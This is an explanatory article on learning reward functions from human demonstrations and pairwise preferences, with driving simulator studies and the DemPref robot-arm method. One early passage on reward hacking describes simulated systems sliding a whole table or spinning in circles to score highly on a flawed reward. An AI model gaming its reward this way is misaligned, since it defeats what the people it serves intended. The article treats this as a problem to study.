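# Combining human preferences and demonstrations in reward learning, and whether the result is what the person intended

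## How demonstrations and preferences are turned into a reward

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what a person wants from their behaviour, then acts on the result. Much of the evidence comes from demonstrations, in which the person carries out the task while the system records, and preferences, in which the person watches two attempts at the task and picks the better one. Demonstrations and preferences can point to different objectives, even when the same person provides both.

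A commuter who wants a car to drive itself to her office could record herself driving there for a week, or she could sit in the passenger seat for two automated rides and name the one she liked more. Suppose she wants a smooth ride, without hard braking, that gets her in on time. Her own driving provides a lot of evidence about that, such as which roads she takes, how early she slows for a light, and how much room she leaves. But the recording also includes the exit she missed on Tuesday and a detour she takes only out of habit. Her choice between the two automated rides is free of driving mistakes, since she did not drive, but it shows only which ride she preferred.

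The commuter's *intended objective* is what she wants the car to achieve, and her feedback may express it badly. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as one whole drive, and a *clip* is a short piece of one. A *demonstration* is a trajectory she produces to show how the task should go. A *preference* is her answer when asked which of two (or a few) trajectories is better. The car's software stores its estimate of what she wants as a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each state or behaviour, and then tries to maximise that number. The reward of a whole trajectory ξ (the Greek letter xi) is commonly written R(ξ) and is usually the sum of the rewards for its steps.

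### Why researchers learn rewards instead of writing them

Writing a reward function directly would be the quickest way to get one, but the trade-offs are hard to specify. If the reward for the commute were minus one point for each minute and minus five for each hard stop, the car would make a hard stop whenever that saved more than five minutes, and few commuters know whether they would want that. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), used driving as their example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), made the same point with household chores. A reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write that function.

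A wrong guess can have serious consequences because the system searches for whatever scores highest. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) cites two cases from simulation. A robot given a simple reward for sliding a block along a table learned to slide the entire table, and a car rewarded for keeping up a high speed on the highway learned to spin in rapid circles. Learned rewards can lead to the same kind of failure, called *reward hacking*, in which the system scores highly on the learned reward through behaviour the person does not want.

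A system could also skip the reward and copy the person's actions directly. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the weakness of this with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. If the robot copies an expert driver, it learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but has no guidance at intersections the expert never visited. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward function from the same drives, assuming that the driver was roughly maximising it. It might infer a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs, which the robot can use on any street. An early paper, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal and derived three algorithms for inferring one. Ng and Russell called the reward function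 "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). The argument for inferring a reward rests mostly on transferability, which helps only if the inferred reward is the right one, because a wrong reward would also carry over to new situations.

### What each signal offers

A demonstration is informative because the person chooses it over many alternatives at once. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates this in a small grid world where a robot walks to a goal past a rug. If a person compares two paths to the goal and chooses the one that doesn't cross the rug, her choice rules out every reward function that favours walking on the rug. It reveals nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. If she instead demonstrates a path around the rug, she rules out those same functions,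 along with those that penalise reaching the goal or favour getting the rug dirty, because she could have crossed the rug, missed the goal or dirtied the rug, and did none of these.

That inference is only as good as the person's ability to demonstrate the behavior she has in mind. Palan and colleagues point out that a robot arm's controls often have fewer degrees of freedom than the arm itself, so even a willing teacher produces clumsy motions. For some robots, no human could give a demonstration at all; Christiano and colleagues mention those with very non-human shapes. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that habits and cognitive biases can also make demonstrations differ from what the demonstrator wants, however skilled she is at the controls.

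A comparison only requires a person to judge. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds on average to compare clips one or two seconds long. But a two-way answer carries at most one bit of information, as Bıyık and colleagues note. One bit is enough to halve the set of remaining candidates, so twenty perfectly chosen questions would single out one reward function from about a million. Real questions yield less information. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car whose owner is already known to like merging at somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether she would prefer 24.9 or 25.1 splits that range exactly in half in theory, but she cannot feel the difference, so her answer is random and provides no information.

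Palan and colleagues describe preferences as more accurate but less informative than demonstrations. Whether preferences are less informative depends on the amount of feedback. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how much of the space of possible rewards remains consistent with each kind of feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest region with five queries of each kind, but with unlimited feedback the order reversed and comparisons left the smallest. A perfect demonstrator shows only the best behaviour, whereas a person answering comparisons can also rank two mediocre or two terrible drives, which helps determine parts of the reward that good behaviour never reveals.

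### The two probability rules

To learn from demonstrations or stated preferences, a system needs a *human model*, which is an assumed rule for how a person with a given objective produces them. Early inverse reinforcement learning assumed a perfect demonstrator. Under that assumption, a single mistake, such as a missed exit while driving, permanently rules out the true reward, and researchers soon adopted a model that allows mistakes. In this model, a *Boltzmann-rational* person is exponentially more likely to choose better options but sometimes chooses worse ones. The model gives the following rules for the two signals.

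| | Demonstration | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Produces trajectory ξ | Picks ξ₁ over ξ₂ |
| Options she chose from | Every possible trajectory | The two on show |
| Probability if her reward is R | exp(βR(ξ)) ÷ the sum of exp(βR(ξ′)) over all trajectories ξ′ | exp(βR(ξ₁)) ÷ [exp(βR(ξ₁)) + exp(βR(ξ₂))] |

The rule for preferences is called the *Bradley–Terry model*, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. The *rationality coefficient*, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, her probability of picking the better option approaches 1.

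Suppose the commuter has three routes, and she values the motorway at 2, the main road at 1 and the back streets at 0. With β = 1, she takes the motorway 67 per cent of the time, the main road 24 per cent and the back streets 9 per cent. With β = 3, she takes the motorway 95 per cent of the time. When asked to compare the motorway with the main road, she picks the motorway with probability 73 per cent at β = 1 and 95 per cent at β = 3.

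Dividing through shows that the preference probability depends only on β times the difference between the two rewards. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts how often one player beats the other. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, so the data cannot determine the zero point. Doubling every reward while halving β also changes nothing, so a system cannot distinguish someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from someone with mild preferences who chooses carefully. Researchers therefore have to set the scale by convention. Bıyık and colleagues, for instance, write the reward as a weighted sum of known features and limit the length of the weight vector to at most one.

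Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form of the Boltzmann rule from the idea that people *satisfice*, or settle for an option that is good enough. If all we know is that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount, the Boltzmann rule is the choice pattern that assumes the least beyond that (formally, it has the highest entropy). A smaller shortfall corresponds to a larger β. This is a good reason to start from the rule when nothing else is known about the person, but it is not evidence that people actually err in this way. Christiano and colleagues had to modify the rule because it predicts almost no wrong answers when one clip is far better than the other, while real annotators still make mistakes. The team therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any answer at 95 per cent.

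There is also no reason to expect one β to fit everything a person does. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observe that earlier work mostly set β to 1, or another fixed value, for all kinds of feedback, although answering a question can be far easier than performing the task. Palan and colleagues had given each signal its own β, and *MAVRL* (2026), a recent method for learning from several feedback types, also uses a separate β for each type when simulating human feedback. β also affects which signal is worth collecting. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrations taught more when the person was highly rational and comparisons taught more when the person was error-prone, even with the same β for both. Someone who picks almost at random from all possible trajectories will mostly pick one that doesn't help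 distinguish between hypotheses about the reward, while the system can choose a pair of trajectories that does.

The demonstration rule has two problems that the preference rule avoids. First, its denominator sums over every possible trajectory. With four actions and fifty steps there are more than 10³⁰ action sequences, and with continuous steering there are infinitely many. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) gives this as a reason why the rule is not generally usable as it stands. In practice, researchers approximate the sum, often from a sample of trajectories. Second, a person can't choose a whole trajectory in advance if chance affects it, for example if a light may turn red on the way. Ghosal and colleagues therefore model a demonstration as a sequence of separate choices, one for each action. The exponent for each choice contains the total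 reward the person can expect after taking that action. The probability of the demonstration is then the product of the probabilities of its actions.

### One formalism for both

The two rules have the same form, which Jeon and colleagues generalized into a scheme they call *reward-rational choice*. To interpret any piece of feedback, a designer specifies three things. The *choice set* is the list of options the person was choosing from. The *grounding function* translates each option into a trajectory, or a distribution over trajectories, because the reward function can only score trajectories. β represents how reliably she chose.

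For a comparison, the choice set is the pair of trajectories on the screen, so the grounding function leaves the options unchanged. A demonstration uses the same grounding, but its choice set is everything the person could have done. The scheme is more useful for less obvious kinds of feedback. If someone switches a robot off halfway through a task, the choice set is "switch off" and "do nothing". The grounding function maps switching off to the trajectory so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing to the trajectory the robot was about to complete. The event can then be treated as an ordinary comparison between the two trajectories. Later researchers have widely adopted the scheme. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) writes six kinds of feedback in this form, and Larian and colleagues use it for four.

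Jeon and colleagues also warn that a system learning from a demonstration may be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. It has to infer those options, whereas in a comparison it displayed them itself. If the commuter has never heard of the new bypass, a model that includes the bypass in her choice set will wrongly treat her usual route as evidence that she prefers it to the bypass.

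### Combining the signals

Once both signals have a probability under each candidate reward, Bayes' rule combines them. The system starts with a prior probability for each candidate and multiplies it by the probability of every piece of feedback it has received:

P(R given all feedback) ∝ P(R) × the probability of each demonstration under R × the probability of each preference under R

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing the results by their total makes them add up to one. Each factor has its own choice set and β. Jeon and colleagues point out that the product works for any mixture of feedback types.

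In the three-route example, suppose the software considers two candidate rewards. Under "speed" the motorway, main road and back streets are worth 2, 1 and 0; under "quiet" they are worth 0, 1 and 2. Both candidates start at 50 per cent, and β is 1 throughout. The commuter first demonstrates the motorway. This choice has probability 67 per cent under "speed" and 9 per cent under "quiet", so "speed" rises to 88 per cent. She then compares two rides and prefers the motorway to the main road, which has probability 73 per cent under "speed" and 27 per cent under "quiet". Multiplying again raises "speed" to 95 per cent.

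The sum in the denominator of the demonstration rule cancels in this example because it is the same for both candidates, but in general it differs between candidates. Palan and colleagues and Bıyık and colleagues leave it out of their updates from demonstrations, which is exact only when the sum is constant. Their initial belief about the reward is therefore an approximation, even if the model of the human is right.

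When the *reward model*, the trained function that estimates the reward, is a neural network, researchers cannot list every candidate reward function. They usually search instead for the single one that makes the feedback most probable. Taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum, so training on both signals means adding a demonstration term to a preference term. The two values of β set the relative weight of these terms. With a higher β for demonstrations, each demonstrated drive outweighs more preference answers.

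### What the multiplication assumes

The arithmetic is sound if three things hold.

The rule assumes that the demonstrations (the week of driving) and the preferences (the verdicts from the passenger seat) are noisy evidence of one fixed reward. This assumption fails when a person wants the car to drive differently from the way she drives, even if she has made no error. It also fails when one person demonstrates and others compare.

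The model of the human has to be correct, including the choice set and the β for each signal. If the software models a careless demonstrator as a careful one, it will treat her mistakes as evidence of what she wants.

The errors must also be independent, meaning that, given the reward, a mistake in one piece of feedback does not make the same mistake more likely in the next. Bıyık and colleagues explicitly assume that a person giving a demonstration does not consider her earlier ones. Habit can violate the independence assumption. In the example above, one motorway drive multiplied the odds of "speed" against "quiet" by about 7.4, so ten such drives multiply them by nearly 500 million. If she takes the motorway every day out of habit, the rule counts one fact about her ten times.

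Studies with drivers, robot arms, Atari games and language models have tested these assumptions. When the assumptions fail, the product still has a maximum, so the software still returns a reward function. If the demonstrations and preferences contradict each other, this function can be a compromise that matches neither.

### Fitting the feedback and finding the objective

A reward function fits the feedback if it makes that feedback probable, but it may still not match the intended objective. Gammelli and colleagues explain that this can happen even with a flawless demonstrator, because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every drive optimal, including the demonstrator's.

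Arguably, the system does not need to identify the expert's true reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes and hard stops, and the weight vector has length at most 1. If the system finds a way of driving whose expected feature totals are within a small distance ε of the expert's, Gammelli and colleagues show that its expected reward differs from hers by at most ε under every such weighting, including the unknown true one. The system therefore does about as well as the expert without knowing what she wanted.

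But that guarantee compares the car with the expert's behaviour, not with what she wants. If the commuter drives worse than she would like to be driven, a car that matches her driving will not meet her objective. The guarantee also covers only the conditions under which the totals match, whereas a learned reward was supposed to help on roads she never drove. More data may not solve the problem, since Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback from a single environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward. A close fit is not a reliable sign of success either. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a very short-sighted demonstrator whose behaviour the Boltzmann model reproduced almost perfectly, but many different rewards fitted that behaviour about equally well.

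The software's 95 per cent confidence about the commuter has the same weakness, because it considered only "speed" and "quiet". She wanted a ride without hard braking, and she took the motorway because it has no traffic lights. As long as the fastest route is also the smoothest, each new drive and answer raises the software's confidence in "speed", but a car that maximises speed will brake late and hard.

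## A driving study: people prefer a different style from their own

A car that learns the commuter's reward from her own driving will drive roughly as she does, and much of the work on personalised cars has assumed that owners want this. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption. The team recorded people driving in a simulator, then gave the same people automated rides in it without telling them that one of the cars reproduced their own driving.

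### The experiment

The fifteen participants were students, mostly aged 18 to 24, with about five and a half years of driving experience on average. The simulator consisted of a classroom projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals. In the first session, each person drove a 9.6-mile route with fourteen manoeuvres and was told to treat the speed limits as they usually would.

In the second session, at a later date, the participants rode as passengers through four tasks taken from that route:

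- changing lanes because the car ahead slows down, then merging back
- the same manoeuvre with a fast car approaching in the other lane
- stopping at a light, then turning left
- turning right on green without stopping

Each passenger experienced every task in four styles: an aggressive one and a defensive one that the team had demonstrated, another participant's, and the passenger's own. In a pilot, people had recognised their own driving by their struggles with the controls, and one remembered stopping too early because "the brake was tight". To disguise the passenger's own style, the team changed the scenery and the surrounding cars, shuffled the order, adjusted the brake and steering, and filtered some of the side-to-side wobble out of the expressway recordings.

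After each task the passengers rated all four styles on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The team also gave each style a defensiveness score by averaging measurements such as the distance to the car ahead, the point where braking began and the speed in turns. For thirteen of the fifteen participants, their own driving scored between the aggressive car and the defensive one.

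### What the passengers preferred

Nine of the fifteen participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. Overall, the preferred styles were significantly more defensive than the participants' own driving (p = .0121). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about one in 83 such studies. The p-value probably overstates the certainty, because the test treated about sixty ratings from fifteen people as independent.

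The other six never preferred a style other than their own. Someone choosing at random among four styles would pick their own style in all four tasks about once in 256 attempts. Tied ratings make this comparison rough, but it suggests that people's driving did carry information about how they wanted to be driven.

The gap also varied by task. It was significant only for the lane change with a fast car approaching and for the stop and left turn. In the simpler lane change, the average gap was reversed. Several participants had left more room than the defensive car did but still preferred the defensive car. One passenger, unknowingly watching a replay, complained that the car had left "more than I would have probably". Making every owner's style a little more cautious would therefore not have fixed the mismatch.

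On each task, 80 to 93 per cent of participants preferred the driving style they believed was closest to their own. Across tasks, the defensiveness of the preferred style correlated at .86 with the defensiveness of the style people thought was theirs. But 46 to 67 per cent of participants misidentified their own style on each task, and the style they thought was theirs correlated at only .40 with their actual style.

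Basu and colleagues concluded that people want a car to drive the way they *think* they drive. The .86 correlation could also arise because passengers who enjoy a ride are more inclined to call its style their own. Both ratings came from the same interview, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

The study also used a small, narrow sample of fifteen students, and its simulator didn't move, so participants couldn't feel the forces that make hard braking unpleasant. They rated only four styles, so the one a person liked best may still be some way from how that person would ideally be driven. Because participants gave ratings instead of choosing between pairs, some styles tied for first place, and the analysis counted every tied style as preferred. The results undermine the assumption behind learning from an owner's driving, but they don't show how far off the learned reward would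 be, because the team didn't fit a reward function to either signal.

### Later evidence

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, ran a similar experiment with better equipment. In a simulator on a moving platform, 32 people steered along a winding rural road while the software controlled the speed and secretly recorded their steering. The participants then rode as passengers and rated their satisfaction out of ten. On average, they gave 8.3 to a passive car, 7.9 to a car that kept to the centre of its lane, 7.0 to a replay of their own steering and 5.7 to a sporty car. Only 18 per cent clearly recognised the replay as their own.

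The replay may have lost partly because it reproduced people's clumsy driving in an unfamiliar simulator, while a computer steered the other three cars. Comparing the passive and lane-centred cars is fairer because both used the same controller. Passengers found the passive car more comfortable and less stressful than the lane-centred one, so differences in steering skill can't fully explain their preferences.

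In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian of Florida Atlantic University surveyed 352 people about how they drive and how a self-driving car should drive. Each answer scored 0 for cautious, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for aggressive. Respondents averaged 0.48 for their own driving and 0.38 for the car. The difference was not statistically significant among those who said they trusted self-driving cars at least somewhat. This suggests that some of the demand for caution comes from distrust and might fade with experience, though there may still be a gap in this group.

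The survey measured only what people say about themselves, and its result does not fully match the simulator study's. Basu's passengers mostly liked the style they thought was their own, whereas the survey's respondents described their own style and then asked for a calmer one. Both groups wanted a more defensive style than their own, which the simulator study measured and the survey's respondents reported themselves. Only the simulator study suggests that people want this because they misjudge how they drive.

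A recent experiment did not limit participants to four fixed styles. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) let fourteen people adjust an automated car in a motion simulator until they were comfortable with it. The resulting rides were slower and smoother than the participants' own driving, with larger gaps to the car ahead and a more central position in the lane. The lane position may reflect the controller more than the participants' preferences, because it was not a setting they could adjust.

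However, some evidence suggests that people prefer a style like their own. Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, took 42 Mercedes-Benz employees onto a real motorway in a defensive automated car. People who drove much like the car rated its comfort at 2.26 on a scale from −3 to 3, while people who drove more aggressively than it did rated it at 1.83. Nobody rode in an aggressive car, so it is unclear whether the more aggressive drivers would have liked one better. Peng reports in a doctoral thesis that both low and high sensation seekers found a defensive style the most comfortable, but also that matching users' own driving on measures such as speed could improve comfort.

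In February 2026, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, described the research on whether drivers want their own style as inconclusive. Some developers still assume that they do. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, assume that users would expect a car to resemble their own habits, although their system also lets users adjust the style. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) presents a benchmark that scores cars on how closely they match a driver's style. A high score would be a poor guide to satisfaction for the nine participants in Basu's study who preferred a style different from their own.

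On balance the evidence favours a car somewhat more cautious than its owner. How much more cautious, and for whom, is much less certain.

### Five causes of disagreement

The commuter may drive differently from how she wants to be driven for several reasons, and the reason determines whether to trust her demonstrations or her preferences.

| Cause | Example | Better evidence of what she wants |
|---|---|---|
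| Lack of skill, or hard controls | She brakes abruptly because the pedal is stiff | Preferences |
| Habit | She takes a detour she has never questioned | Preferences, if one ride shows the alternative |
| Mistaken self-image | She asks for a car that "drives like me", imagining a calmer driver than she is | Preferences between unlabelled rides |
| Attitude to risk | She stops at yellow lights she would almost certainly clear | Preferences if she misjudges the odds; demonstrations if she dislikes gambling |
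| Change of role | She follows closely at the wheel but hates it as a passenger | Whichever signal she gives in the role she will have |

**Skill and controls.** Basu's participants with a year or less of driving experience could not use the simulator properly, and others struggled to re-centre the wheel. A driver would say she didn't intend errors like these if someone pointed them out. If the errors fall equally on both sides of what she intended, averaging over many drives removes most of them. If a stiff pedal makes her brake late every time, averaging won't help, but her preferences between rides will still show that she wants to brake earlier.

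More data can make the problem of habit worse, as with the commuter's ten motorway drives. Schwager and colleagues report that drivers who override their cruise control do so consistently at a few curves, but not at other similar ones. A driver may know something about that curve, or she may just always brake there. Recordings of her driving fit both explanations. Taking her round the curve both ways and asking which she prefers would help to show which is right, although she may still favour her usual way because it is familiar.

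The commuter can drive, and choose between two rides, without an accurate picture of her own driving. An inaccurate picture becomes a problem when a designer takes her request to "drive like me" literally and copies her recordings. It is unclear how badly people misjudge their own style. Vasile and colleagues found that self-described style correlated fairly strongly with measured style (a rank correlation of .49), and their participants expected a co-driver to describe them as sportier than they described themselves.

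People may also judge similarity on only part of a drive. Kamaraj, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Subjective Similarity of Automated Driving Styles to Objective Distance-Based Similarity*, had 24 people drive through junctions in a simulator and then ride through them in automated cars. The measured match between the person's and the car's speed profiles predicted how similar the car felt on the approach to a junction, but not on the way out. People might therefore feel that a car drives like them if it brakes as they do, even if it accelerates quite differently.

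In a study of risk, *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked thirty people to imagine returning a rental car as a traffic light turns yellow. Stopping meant a fine for returning the car late, and accelerating risked a $500 ticket for running a red light. When the light had only a 5 per cent chance of turning red, accelerating had the higher expected reward, but most people chose to stop. In a second task, people worked with a robot arm to build either a stable tower of cups worth 20 points or an unstable one worth 105 that collapsed 80 per cent of the time. The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, but people built the stable one in 75 per cent of the in-person trials.

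The Boltzmann rule can't reproduce this pattern with the true reward, because with two options it gives the one with the higher expected reward at least a 50 per cent chance at any β. A system that relied on the rule would have to change the reward to fit the choices, perhaps by inferring that the driver likes stopping at lights. Kwon and colleagues predicted the choices more accurately with *cumulative prospect theory*, a model from behavioural economics in which people can overweight small probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains.

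Whether the person knows the outcome when she chooses matters more than whether she gives demonstrations or preferences. The people in the traffic-light study were already answering questions, so replacing demonstrations with preferences would not automatically solve the problem. At the wheel, the commuter has to decide before she knows whether the light will change, but if she compares two recorded rides, she can see whether the car cleared it. Recordings are therefore better evidence when she misjudges the odds, because the car can combine her judgement of each outcome with the true probabilities. But if she understands the odds and still dislikes the gamble, her caution is part of what she wants, and her comparisons of the recordings will not reflect it. Kwon and colleagues call the cautious choices suboptimal, which assumes that people are trying to maximise the average reward.

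A passenger, unlike the driver, can't control the car and often can't anticipate what it will do next. Basu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. Vasile and colleagues asked participants to drive half the route normally and to demonstrate, on the other half, the style they would want from an automated car. On a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), the two halves averaged .38 and .36, which was not a significant difference. The same people then rode in the automated car, which averaged .18, and 26 of the 42 named its style as one they would choose.

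Participants could name more than one style, and the ride may have changed some of their preferences. Still, people seem to have trouble driving the way they will want to be driven, even when they are demonstrating in order to teach.

Cruise control falls between the two roles, because the car sets the speed while the driver supervises and can intervene. Schwager and colleagues used those interventions as feedback. People tend to correct a car late and then overdo it, so the software applied each pedal correction up to three seconds earlier and averaged the result with the car's own planned speed. Drivers could correct the new speed again on the next trip. In a simulator, 40 of 43 people rated the adapted speed profile above the original, and the share of driving time with an active correction fell from 55 to 23 per cent. Everyone tried the original system first, so practice may explain some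 of the improvement. One advantage of this feedback is that people gave it in the same role in which they would later use the system.

### An error, or two objectives?

When the mismatch comes from poor skill or an unexamined habit, the commuter would probably withdraw one of the two signals on reflection. But when it comes from a change of role, she can endorse both. For example, she might leave a one-second gap when she drives and want a two-second gap when the car drives, because at the wheel she sees the brake lights ahead and has her foot ready, while as a passenger she has to trust the car.

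She may want the same thing in both seats, to feel safe and arrive on time, and a reward function that scored her experience could represent this as one objective. But the reward functions in the previous section score trajectories, which consist of speeds, gaps and turns. A one-second gap should score high when she drives and low when she is a passenger, so no single function of the trajectory fits both cases. Even if her objective is fixed, the system needs either two reward functions or one that also takes her role as an input.

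Adjusting β can't fix this, because she may be choosing reliably both as a driver and as a passenger. If the software treats her drives and her passenger-seat answers as equally weighted evidence of one reward, it may learn to keep a gap of about 1.5 seconds, which is neither how she drives nor how she wants to be driven.

Basu responded by dropping demonstrations in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the driving study. Its methods learn from passengers' choices between pairs of trajectories, and some of the questions also ask why the person prefers one. This avoids the problem that people drive differently from how they want to be driven, but it also gives up information that doesn't depend on who is driving, such as where the commuter's office is and which entrance she uses. A system could use her drives as evidence about the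 destination and her answers as a passenger for speeds and following distances, provided its designers know in advance which parts of the reward depend on who is driving.

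## A robot arm: demonstrations first, then questions

In 2019, Palan and colleagues introduced DemPref (short for "demonstrations and preferences"), a method for teaching robots. A person first demonstrates the task, which gives the software a rough estimate of the reward, and then answers questions about their preferences to refine that estimate. Bıyık and colleagues later added a better way to choose the questions, a rule for when to stop asking, and a theorem that demonstrations should come first.

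Both teams tested it on a Fetch, a wheeled robot with a seven-jointed arm. The gripper has to get as close as possible to a goal without hitting a block, and it has to stay low so that it doesn't knock things over. The designers describe each trajectory ξ by three features: the gripper's average distance to the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance from the block. The reward is a weighted sum of these features,

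R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ),

where Φ(ξ) is the list of feature values and w is the list of weights. The designers supply the features, and the software learns only the weights.

### From a demonstration to a belief

At the start, the software treats every weight vector of length at most one as equally likely. After the demonstrations, its belief about the weights is

b₀(w) ∝ exp(β_D × w · (sum of Φ over the demonstrations)).

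Here β_D is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations, which Bıyık and colleagues usually set to 0.02. At that value, if the demonstration scores 50 points higher under one candidate than under another, the odds of the first candidate over the second rise by a factor of 2.7. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes DemPref, sets the coefficient for comparisons to 1.

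This formula leaves out the denominator of the demonstration rule. As a result, measuring height from the floor instead of the table would change the belief after a demonstration, even though every trajectory's height would rise by the same amount and the best trajectory would stay the same. With the full rule, the added height would cancel.

In the second stage, the robot shows two trajectories and the person picks one. The software updates its belief using the Bradley–Terry probability of her answer, then chooses the next question. Finding the best sequence of questions is intractable in general, so the software chooses *greedily*, taking whichever question looks best at that moment.

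### Choosing a question

The 2019 version chose questions by *volume removal*. Each answer multiplies the belief in every candidate by a probability below one, so the total belief shrinks before the software rescales it. Volume removal picks the question with the largest expected shrinkage. If p is the predicted probability, averaged over the current belief, that the person picks the left-hand trajectory, the expected shrinkage is 2p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.5, when p is 0.5.

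If the robot shows the same trajectory twice, the person can only guess, so p is 50 per cent and the question gets the highest possible score. Her answer halves the belief in every candidate, and rescaling puts each one back where it was, so the software learns nothing. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options is always among the highest-scoring under volume removal, however many options it has. Bıyık argues that volume removal works in practice because the search usually settles on a question that is only locally best, and such questions tend to be more useful than the global optimum.

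*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposed *information gain* as a replacement, and Bıyık and colleagues built it into DemPref:

information gain = (software's uncertainty about the answer) − (person's own uncertainty, averaged over the candidate weights)

Both terms are entropies measured in bits. A coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer known in advance has 0. For each question below, the software assigns both answers the same probability.

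| Question | Software's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same trajectory twice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two similar trajectories; she picks the better one 73 per cent of the time | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Two very different trajectories; she picks the better one 99 per cent of the time | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.5 |

Volume removal gives these questions the same score. Information gain is higher for the one that the person can answer confidently, so it favors easy questions without a separate term to reward them.

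The software calculates the person's uncertainty from the difference in reward between two trajectories, so a question counts as "easy" if one is much better for her, even if the two are hard to compare by eye. Bıyık and colleagues also cite later research suggesting that easy questions can mislead people into thinking the robot hasn't understood what it has already learned.

### The stopping rule and the order theorem

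Questions take up the person's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question from its information gain. The robot stops asking when the result is negative for even the best available question. To set the penalty, a designer has to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of the person's time.

Under the order theorem, collecting demonstrations before choosing the questions yields at least as much information about the weights as the reverse order. The proof splits the total into the information from the demonstrations and the information the answers add. The demonstrations contribute the same amount in either order. According to the proof, the answers add at least as much when the software uses the demonstrations to choose the questions.

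The proof holds for a single question. The software picks the best question given what the demonstrations showed, so a question chosen without them can't do better. The proof would also hold for a robot that planned the best whole sequence of questions, because that robot could always use the plan it would have made without the demonstrations. But DemPref chooses greedily, picking the best next question each time, and that question can lead to a worse pair of questions. Bıyık restates the proof with the same inequality and calls the questions "(greedily) optimal", but this doesn't prove the result for a series of questions chosen greedily.

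A small example shows the inequality failing. Suppose a person has one of four equally likely objectives. She wants the arm high or low and doesn't mind its speed, or she wants it fast or slow and doesn't mind its height. People who mind the height also like the arm to pass wide of the block, while people who mind the speed like it to pass close. The robot can ask about three things:

- Height. People who mind the height answer reliably, and the others answer at random.
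- Speed. People who mind the speed answer reliably, and the others answer at random.
- Passing distance. The answer shows with 90 per cent reliability whether she minds the height or the speed.

Without a demonstration, the question about passing distance provides 0.53 bits of information, and each of the others provides 0.50. The greedy robot therefore asks about passing distance first, then about height or speed, depending on the answer. The second question provides 0.90 bits.

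Now suppose she demonstrates first, and the demonstration makes it 70 per cent likely that she minds the height. The height question would then yield 0.70 bits and the passing-distance question 0.46, so the robot asks them in that order and gains 1.16 bits. It would have gained 1.36 bits by following the plan it would have made without the demonstration. The demonstration adds 0.12 bits either way, so with two greedy questions this robot learns more by asking first.

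The reason is that information gain lacks *adaptive submodularity*, as Bıyık and colleagues say. The usual guarantee for greedy choice requires this property, under which no particular answer could make a later question more valuable. Information gain is only *submodular*, which here means that a question fixed in advance doesn't become more valuable, on average, after the person has answered another one. In the example, the height question is worth 0.50 bits at first and either 0.90 or 0.10 after the passing-distance answer, which still averages 0.50. But the robot sees that answer before it chooses, so it can always pick whichever question has risen to 0.90.

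The proof of the stopping rule has the same gap, because it treats later questions as if the robot had fixed them in advance. If the rule subtracts 0.6 bits for every question in the example, a robot without a demonstration stops at once, since its best question would yield only 0.53 bits. Two questions would have yielded 1.43 bits, more than the 1.20 subtracted for them.

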